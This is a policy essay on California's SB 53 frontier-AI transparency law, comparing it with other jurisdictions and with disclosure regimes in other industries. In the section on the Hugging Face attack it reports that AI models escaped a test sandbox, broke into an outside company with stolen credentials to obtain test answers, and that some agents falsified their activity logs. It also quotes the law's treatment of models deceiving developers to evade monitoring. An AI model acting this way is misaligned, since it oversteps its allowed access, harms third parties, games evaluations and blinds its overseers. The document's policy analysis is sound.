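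The developer must publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than the model's release. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

A lab doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

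Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
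- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only deception is reportable before anybody has come to harm.

The law forbids developers to silence or punish employees who warn the authorities, or certain colleagues, of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traced this narrow eligibility to late amendments. Other employees can still use California's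 general whistleblower law, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct, not of dangers that break no law.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue about every eight minutes. In the earlier example, a new model would bring in $2 billion a month, so launching it one day sooner is worth about $67 million. The fine alone would not deter a lab from breaking its framework to avoid a delay, though a lawsuit and the publicity might. The penalty also applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking this fine.

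### Why the law rewards vague promises

SB 53 specifies which subjects a lab must cover, lets the lab decide what to promise on them, and makes those promises enforceable. Precise promises are easier to break than vague ones, so a lab that makes them takes on more legal risk.

Suppose a lab is considering a promise never to release a model that scores above a stated level on a danger test. The promise is worth making if

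*V* > *q* · (*B* + *F*),

where *V* is the value of the trust it earns, *q* is the chance that the lab will later break it, *B* is the damage from bad publicity and legal costs, and *F* is the fine. Take *q* to be 20%. Before the law, with *B* at $20 million and no fine, the promise had to earn trust worth $4 million. If a court case would raise *B* to $50 million and add a $1 million fine, it has to earn $10.2 million. A promise to "apply appropriate safeguards" earns less trust, but a court would struggle to find that the lab had broken it.

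A larger fine would not solve this, because it would give the lab more reason to keep its promises but also more reason to avoid making them. If the fine were $10 million, the precise promise would have to earn the lab $12 million to be worth making. A legal minimum for what frameworks must contain would prevent labs from leaving the required promises out.

Labs can also rewrite a promise instead of breaking it. SB 53 lets a large developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This makes precise promises less risky for labs but less valuable to everyone else. The deadline seems to run from the change itself, so a lab could sell a model for weeks before the public sees the rule that allowed it.

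Anthropic campaigned for SB 53 but did not submit its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework. According to Gallagher, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect, which defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but that promise was in the voluntary policy, not the document California can enforce. A company might reasonably want a short, stable legal document alongside a policy it revises often, but the incentive to avoid enforceable commitments would lead to the same choice.

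There is a good argument for letting labs write their own frameworks anyway. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. If legislators had fixed a list of required tests in 2025, they would probably have left out tests for some of the faults that labs found in 2026. But flexible frameworks work only if somebody notices when a lab uses them to promise very little.

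### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

About six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project made the first public allegation that a lab had broken it. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required for models with High cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards" for that level.

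OpenAI argued that its ambiguously worded framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quoted OpenAI as saying it was "confident in our compliance". The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release.

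OpenAI treated two uncertain abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability in cybersecurity, but assumed that it did because it could not rule this out. It also had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, yet concluded from indirect tests that the model lacked it. Those tests may have been good enough, and the model had crossed every warning threshold in cybersecurity. But the system card also presents the model as able to take on long-running tasks, so a cautious reading of the framework would have called for the extra safeguards.

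Under SB 53, failing to follow a framework and making a misleading statement about following it are separate violations. The law excuses a misleading statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading, an honest mistake might therefore excuse the company's statements about its safeguards but not its failure to have them. Fines for one violation of each kind would total at most $2 million.

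The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no enforcement action over the model is publicly known. This does not clear OpenAI, since Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building a programme to hold AI companies to account that month, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Until a court rules on a case like this, labs will not know how much ambiguity they can get away with.

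### An attack that OpenAI did not have to report

SB 53's incident rules faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models found an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, partly with stolen credentials. They had apparently reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to OpenAI's hacking test.

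California officials decided that OpenAI had no duty to report any of this. A deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

KQED also attributed the gap to an exemption for safety evaluations, but the statute exempts only deception, and only in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. About two weeks after state officials gave their view, METR and Redwood Research reported that some of the agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks much like deceiving a developer to avoid monitoring. OpenAI may therefore have had a duty to report after all, if the deception also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

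OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, though Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and might have traced it. OpenAI also decided what outsiders could examine. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had investigated the problem. A regulator would want to know both, but SB 53 did not require OpenAI to file a report that California could have used to start asking.

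Officials have used other legal powers instead. OpenAI made binding security commitments to California attorney general Rob Bonta when he cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to the newsletter Shopifreaks, which relays Politico's reporting in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Alabama has no frontier AI law like California's, but its attorney general issued a subpoena, according to his office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

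### What labs published before and after the law

The leading labs were already doing much of what SB 53 requires. The legislature acknowledged this in the act, but found that some developers' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient.

SB 53 would have made the clearest difference in the 2025 cases of late or missing documents. A large developer that repeated xAI's six-week delay in publishing test results for Grok 4 would now break the law. It is less clear whether Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card would, because Google called the model experimental, and the law does not treat sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation as a release. OpenAI's remark that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would not matter, because the legal definition depends on computing power.

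Labs have not always published their reports on new models promptly since January. OpenAI published its card for GPT-5.3-Codex with the model. But Google released a new version of Deep Think on 12 February and relied at first on its tests of an older model. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days without its own report. Google could reply that the update was not a substantial modification, and SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain in its framework how it decides what is substantial.

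Labs have also written documents for legal and governance purposes. Anthropic published its compliance framework around the new year, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It is hard to attribute everything labs have published since January to SB 53, because the EU's rules, more capable models and embarrassing incidents also gave them reasons to publish more.

The summaries of risk from internal use may be the law's most important addition, because labs use their strongest models before anybody else does. The public cannot read these summaries, so it cannot tell whether they are any good or even whether labs send them. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual reports in 2027, but these will contain only anonymised, combined information about critical incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at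 the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

### New York, Illinois and the EU

Labs write their own safety frameworks in New York, Illinois and the EU, as they do in California. The rules differ more in how quickly labs must report incidents, who checks their claims and how large the penalties for a breach can be.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
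|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Published July 2025; EU can impose fines since August 2026 |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | No compulsory audit | No compulsory audit | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; EU can test models |
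| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Civil penalties | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's law resembles California's but may be stricter in practice. Pozza, Scott and White explain in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the attorney general can also enforce some of the duties. The penalties in the table come from Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

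The bill New York's legislature first passed went further than California's law. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The state could have sued a lab for being careless even if the lab had kept every promise it made. The governor made her approval conditional on amendments that brought the law closer to California's, which has no such duty.

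Illinois went furthest in checking compliance. It is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors will check whether companies meet their own standards. An audit can catch a lab that breaks a specific commitment, but a lab whose framework commits it to little would pass easily, so audits slightly strengthen the incentive to be vague. The 72-hour deadline in the table comes from Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third‑Party Audits of Frontier AI*, which describes the bill shortly before the governor signed it.

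The EU's AI Act is binding, and following the voluntary Code of Practice is an accepted way for a lab to show that it complies. A lab that refuses to follow the Code has to show this by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Labs send their full safety reports to the European Commission's AI Office, but the public may see only summaries.

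Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion for a company earning $67 billion a year, Anthropic's third-quarter rate. That is about 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, which companies normally have five days to report. The attack on Hugging Face may well have qualified, but it happened before the Commission could impose fines, and no public record shows whether OpenAI reported it to the AI Office.

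### Could Washington override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. Congress has not yet passed a law that overrides it. President Trump called for a single federal standard in November 2025 and signed an executive order to that end a month later (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The order lets federal agencies challenge state laws, but a president cannot repeal them. According to Gallagher, the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement to publish safety frameworks.

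A more serious attempt followed in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a 269-page draft from a Republican and a Democrat that would freeze state laws for three years. The freeze would apply to laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft would replace those laws with federal duties that closely resemble those in the three state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good.

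In the meantime, state laws act as something close to a national standard because labs sell the same models everywhere, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, still listed adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California needs to secure.

### How the industry shaped SB 53

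Companies also pressure lawmakers. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53 that would have required labs to undergo audits and be able to shut down their models. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Wiener replaced it with the narrower SB 53, which industry opposition narrowed further.

An official analysis from September 2025, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), gives unusually direct evidence of that influence. It lists changes that lawmakers made to the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protections for contractors, and made risk assessments of internal models confidential. They also limited some types of critical incident to those that cause actual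 harm. The analysis names trade groups as opponents and Anthropic as a supporter. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

OpenAI was lobbying against SB 53 at the time, and warned in a public letter to Newsom in August 2025 that small companies would struggle with the cost of state rules. A year later it asked California to make the law stronger. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, including "conduct that could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

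The attack on Hugging Face almost certainly helped to change OpenAI's position, because the proposed wording describes what its models had just done. The attack may have shown OpenAI that the danger was real, or it may have led the company to try to influence new rules that it could no longer prevent. Both explanations are plausible and fit the timing. A coalition of states had written to the company earlier in August, and Alabama announced its subpoena on 21 August, the day OpenAI published its request.

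### Sincere requests or protection from rivals?

Established companies sometimes welcome regulation because it burdens newcomers more, which economists consider a form of regulatory capture. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warning that OpenAI's proposals could create a "moat" around large labs. OpenAI made much the same point in its 2025 letter: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." If monitoring cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 4% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 0.03% at one that earns $67 billion.

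The thresholds in SB 53 weaken the argument that large labs want to keep others out. A start-up that trains its models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under the act, whatever its revenue. The companies most at risk are second-tier labs large enough to be covered but too small to absorb the cost easily. A new rule with a much lower threshold would be better evidence for the argument.

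The first argument that OpenAI is sincere is that, by its own account, its stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A lab that already takes such precautions gains if its rivals must take them too, and race models predict that it will want a rule requiring this. The public also gains if the precautions work, so a lab's selfish reason for wanting the rule does not make the rule bad.

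Dario Amodei's November 2026 proposals are more demanding. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that a lab should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan regulatory capture, an accusation he had already made against Anthropic in 2025.

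The waiting period would hurt the leading lab less than it first appears to. If Anthropic were four months ahead of a rival and both had to wait three months at the same level of ability, the gap would shrink to one month while Anthropic waited, then return to four months when the rival waited. Anthropic would permanently lose its lead only to a competitor the rule did not cover, such as a foreign one. The rule would still delay Anthropic's income, but it is weak evidence that the company would sacrifice its position.

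Amodei's proposal to let the government block training is better evidence of sincerity. That government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June, and its Pentagon still labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A company interested only in protecting its business would have good reason to fear that officials might use the power against it. Amodei may have expected Anthropic to help write the rules, or a future government to apply them, but he could not count on either.

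Labs also have influence without lobbying, because few people outside them understand the technology. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another author has joined the California office that receives incident reports. As a result, the people who write the rules, those who apply them and those who work under them often know one another and share assumptions. These moves are not improper, and a regulator needs people who understand the technology.

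Labs and their staff have also funded opposing sides of the debate over AI regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposed Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI gave hundreds of thousands of dollars in support of Wiener's run for Congress, according to Mission Local. The positions of OpenAI's staff, its president and the company itself have therefore differed, so a single public statement from the company is a poor guide to which laws its money will support.

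## Does compulsory disclosure make an industry safer?

SB 53 has applied for less than a year, which is too short to show whether it has prevented any harm. Other industries have had compulsory disclosure for much longer, and economists have measured its effects on injuries, illness and deaths. Disclosure made US mines safer but seems to have harmed some heart patients. It may not have made Los Angeles restaurants safer, though that is its most famous success story.

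### Records that reach investors and diners

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July, Congress required every company that reports to the SEC and owns a US mine to include the mine's serious safety violations in its financial reports, even if the violations make no difference to investors. The government had been publishing records of these violations on its website since 2000, so the rule changed only who was likely to see them.

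*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines under the rule with 23,500 whose owners did not report to the SEC. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in one group from the change in the other to remove the effect of anything that affected all mines equally. Citations for safety violations, per hour of inspection, fell by 11% relative to the other mines. Injuries that killed or permanently disabled someone, or kept them off work for at least a week, fell by 13%. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010 and had responded alike to a 2006 law that applied to all mines, so public anger about disasters probably doesn't explain the difference. But coal mines under the rule produced 7.1% less per hour worked, which cost them about 0.9%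 of revenue.

Investors seem to have been part of the reason. Companies must tell them within four business days if an inspector orders them to deal with an imminent danger in one of their mines. After such announcements, the companies' shares fell by an average of 0.41% relative to the market over two days. Before the rule, similar orders posted on the government's website had no detectable effect on share prices. Mutual funds also cut their holdings, especially funds that promised to invest responsibly. But the fall in share prices is only weakly statistically significant. Executives may also simply have started paying attention to the records because they had to sign off on them every quarter.

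In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows, where customers could see them. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose by about 5%. Restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B. Before the grades, revenue had not responded to inspection scores. The higher scores could have meant only that inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions. They concluded that the grades had cut food-related admissions by 20%.

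That last figure became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since introduced grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people cited the figure in 61% of the debates it identified. But the paper also extended the hospital records from 5 years to 26, and found that southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the grades arrived. Cases had peaked in 1994 and were still falling in 1998. The original method showed the same "effect" in the other southern counties, none of which had changed its grading rules.

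Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that the decline still held when compared with northern and central California, and that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that admissions fell just as sharply across all of it within three months, before inspectors could have graded most restaurants. The outbreak appeared to come mainly from a single egg ranch, and California had since tightened its egg safety rules.

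The outbreak is the more convincing explanation. Ho and colleagues did not retest the findings on scores and revenue, so the grades probably changed where people ate, but the Los Angeles data no longer show that they reduced illness. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that after New York City introduced grades, its rate of salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. But comparing one city with the rest of its state can miss another local cause, as it did in Los Angeles.

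### When providers choose their cases

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass operations by hospital and surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but doctors know things about a patient that do not appear in the data. Surgeons could therefore improve their published rates by turning away the riskiest patients.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, 2% of whom die, and 20 sicker ones, 10% of whom die. On average, 3.6 patients die, so the published death rate is 3.6%. The surgeon then turns away half the sicker patients, whose risk of death without the operation is 15%. The published rate falls to 2.9%, but average deaths among the same 100 people rise to 4.1.

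*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) covers elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had an operation. Compared with other states, New York and Pennsylvania shifted bypass operations towards healthier patients. In an earlier survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the published death rates. Among sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital the year before, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks rose by 0.5 points from 5.5%. Among patients who had the operation, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, so the policy would have looked successful in a study of those patients alone.

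Publication also did some good, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Dranove and colleagues had data for at most the first four years, so later improvements in surgery could have outweighed the harm. A frontier lab can choose what it is judged on even more freely than a surgeon can choose patients, because it decides which dangers to test for and how much effort to put into the tests.

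### Near misses in the air and crashes on the road

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same ridge. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates US aviation, set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975. It handed the scheme to the space agency NASA a year later, because pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA staff strip out names, look for hazards and alert the people who can fix them. A pilot who reports an unintentional mistake within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, though not if it involved a crime or an accident.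 People have since filed about two million reports.

A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It publishes detailed findings and cannot fine anyone. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) cites the view that shared records like these account for much of the improvement in aviation safety. That is plausible but hard to test, because the whole country adopted the system at once while aircraft, training and radar were also improving. *Beyond Training* draws lessons for AI from aviation, which separates reporting from liability and keeps airlines, regulators and investigators independent of one another. Without these separations, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

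Crash reporting for driverless cars is a closer parallel to AI, because the companies also compete and keep their software secret. Since 2021, an order from the US road safety agency, NHTSA, has required them to report crashes. Earlier notices were limited and inconsistent between companies. The current version of the order gives companies five days to report the most severe crashes and requires monthly reports of others, according to NHTSA. If the agency finds a defect, it can get the vehicles repaired or taken off the road.

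A legal duty to report does not guarantee an honest report. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, which later fined it $1.5 million. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, which hurt the company more than the fine. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

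Even honest reports may teach other companies little. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* notes that a company can ask to keep three items confidential, including its description of how the crash happened. Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed 12 employees of driverless-car companies about why firms rarely share more than the minimum. The employees saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. The data are also expensive to prepare and reveal how a company builds and improves its software, so sharing them causes friction even between teams in the same firm.

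Twelve interviews cannot show how common these views are, but Anthropic gave a similar reason when it redacted METR's evidence. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest sharing dangerous road scenarios on a common platform, but not the software that handles them. AI labs could likewise share the instructions, tools and simulated network an agent had when it misbehaved, while keeping their training methods private.

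### Who reacts, and what goes wrong

Disclosure gives a company a reason to improve only if somebody reacts to it. Diners reacted in Los Angeles, investors probably did in mining, and officials did in Cruise's case. Managers may also act before anyone outside the company does, because a number they must sign off on every quarter is hard to ignore.

When readers reward a number, though, companies may improve only that number. Phillip Leslie told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that health insurers might adapt to a grading system even where its criteria did not suit them. The grades can also be unreliable. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Daniel Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York. Some incidents may also go unreported. Christensen and colleagues left minor injuries out of their study because miners who earn safety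 bonuses may not report them.

Other disclosure systems fail because nobody can use the reports. A restaurant grade is one letter, while a system card can run to more than 200 pages. Even a clear, honest report achieves nothing if its readers have no power or no reason to act.

### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

Frontier AI has no agreed measure of safety comparable to injury rates in mining or death rates in surgery. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that the main sources disagree on what an incident is. The EU's definition covers only harm that has happened, the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses, and SB 53 includes some deception that has not yet hurt anyone. SB 53 also does not prescribe any tests. A common test would help, but labs could train their models to pass it, so its owner would have to keep the questions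 secret and replace them often.

Readers struggle to compare labs because each lab mostly runs its own tests, and incident counts mislead unless readers also know how much people use each model. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that a more harmful system can look like a more widely used one. For example, if Lab A reports 30 incidents in 10 billion conversations and Lab B reports 10 in 1 billion, Lab A has three times as many incidents but less than a third of Lab B's rate.

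Whether the victims are customers depends on the harm. A business that loses files to a careless agent can change supplier, much as a diner can avoid a restaurant with a C hygiene grade. The victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease may never have used the model. Mining offers some hope for such cases, since the people at risk were workers and the pressure to improve safety seems to have come partly from investors. It also suggests an inexpensive reform. Lawmakers could require listed AI companies to put their worst safety results in their financial reports, whether or not the results matter to shareholders. This would cover Anthropic, whose shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026, but not labs that are still private.

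Someone must also be able to act on a report. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a law under which officials trust labs to manage risks but can check their claims, an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had outlined. SB 53 also requires labs to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) understates the law when it says it merely provides "disclosure of intentions". But the law's critics are right that it does not let California keep a dangerous model off the market. The European Commission can, so EU rules come much closer to ensuring that someone can act on a report.

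SB 53 protects only some employees who report incidents, and it gives labs no immunity for reporting them. Reports from staff matter because automatic monitors miss many incidents. In a study of cloud services for generative AI that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of incidents. An engineer who notices that an agent has escaped its test environment, perhaps because of the engineer's own mistake, needs to be able to say so without fear of losing their job.

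### Public reports and confidential ones

Customers and investors can't read confidential reports, so the reports don't make them more demanding. But people will admit things in confidential reports to NASA that they would never make public. Confidentiality also reduces the risk that a rival will learn from a warning how far ahead a lab is.

Aviation keeps reports of near misses confidential and investigates serious accidents in public, and AI could adopt much the same division. Labs would publish reports of actual harm to outsiders, along with the results of common tests, and report near misses privately to a body with no power to punish them. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for reporting near misses in AI.

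Reports from AI labs would be harder to anonymise than reports from pilots, though, because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots and perhaps a dozen frontier labs. A summary of a case in which a model broke into a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the news. The confidential body might have to combine several cases before publishing a lesson, or wait until the details no longer identified the lab, and meanwhile another lab could make the same mistake. The body could reduce that risk by privately warning the other labs at once.

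Immunity for those who report also needs limits. Protecting an engineer who admits an honest error seems safe, but releasing a lab from liability because it filed a report would be much riskier, since liability is one of the few things that make labs pay for harm to outsiders. A compromise would stop officials from using the report itself as evidence but still let victims sue over the harm.

### How to test SB 53

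The number of incidents that labs report is an unreliable measure of whether SB 53 works, because it could rise even if the law reduced incidents. If there were 100 incidents before the law and labs reported 20% of them, the public would hear of 20. If the law cut incidents to 60 but raised the share reported to 50%, the public would hear of 30.

A better outcome to measure is the failure rate on a fixed set of tests that outsiders write, keep secret and run on models from before and after the law. The tests might measure how often a model helps with a disguised cyberattack or breaks the rules of a simulated network. The result would not depend on how many people use a model or how willingly its maker reports problems. Labs may have started preparing for SB 53 before Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, so the earlier group should include only models released before that summer. Researchers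 would have to start soon, because labs retire old models.

For comparison, researchers could use developers that meet the law's computing threshold but earn too little to face its heaviest duties. These companies differ from the leaders in many other ways, so the study should also compare dangers that SB 53 covers with faults it doesn't, such as sycophancy. Ho and colleagues used the same structure to retest the restaurant grades, with other digestive illnesses as the second comparison. Handan-Nader and Ho later judged those illnesses a poor comparison, because their trend in Los Angeles already differed from the trend elsewhere before the grades. Researchers would have to check sycophancy for the same problem. The estimated effect is

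*E* = (*L*<sub>c</sub> − *L*<sub>o</sub>) − (*S*<sub>c</sub> − *S*<sub>o</sub>),

where *L* and *S* are the changes in failure rate at large and smaller developers, *c* stands for covered dangers and *o* for other faults. Suppose failures at large developers fall by 10 percentage points on covered dangers and 4 on other faults, while those at smaller developers fall by 5 and 3. Then *E* is −6 − (−2), or −4 points, so the law would appear to have cut failures by 4 points.

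The main source of bias would be any other pressure on large labs to work on the same dangers at the same time. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began five months before SB 53 took effect, and its power to fine began seven months after. The attack on Hugging Face came between those two dates. Any of these could mislead researchers as the salmonella outbreak did. If the improvement was already visible in models from the first half of 2026, the attack could not have caused it, though the EU's rules still could have. Researchers could also repeat the calculation as if SB 53 had started a year earlier. If they found a similar effect, something other than the law would probably be responsible.

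The other difficulty is the small number of developers. Suppose each group has six, and the gap between covered and other changes typically varies by 10 points from one developer to the next. The estimate would have to reach about 13 points before researchers could confidently rule out chance. If models fail 20% of the tests, an improvement proportional to the one in mining would be only 2.6 points. A study could therefore miss a worthwhile effect, so finding none would not show that the law had failed.

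Researchers have a better chance of detecting a change in disclosure itself. They could count the days between a model's release and the publication of its results on catastrophic risks. For Grok 4, xAI took six weeks. According to the Carnegie Endowment report, SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later policies, so faster and fuller publication would show that the law was achieving part of its purpose, even before anyone could tell whether the models had become safer.
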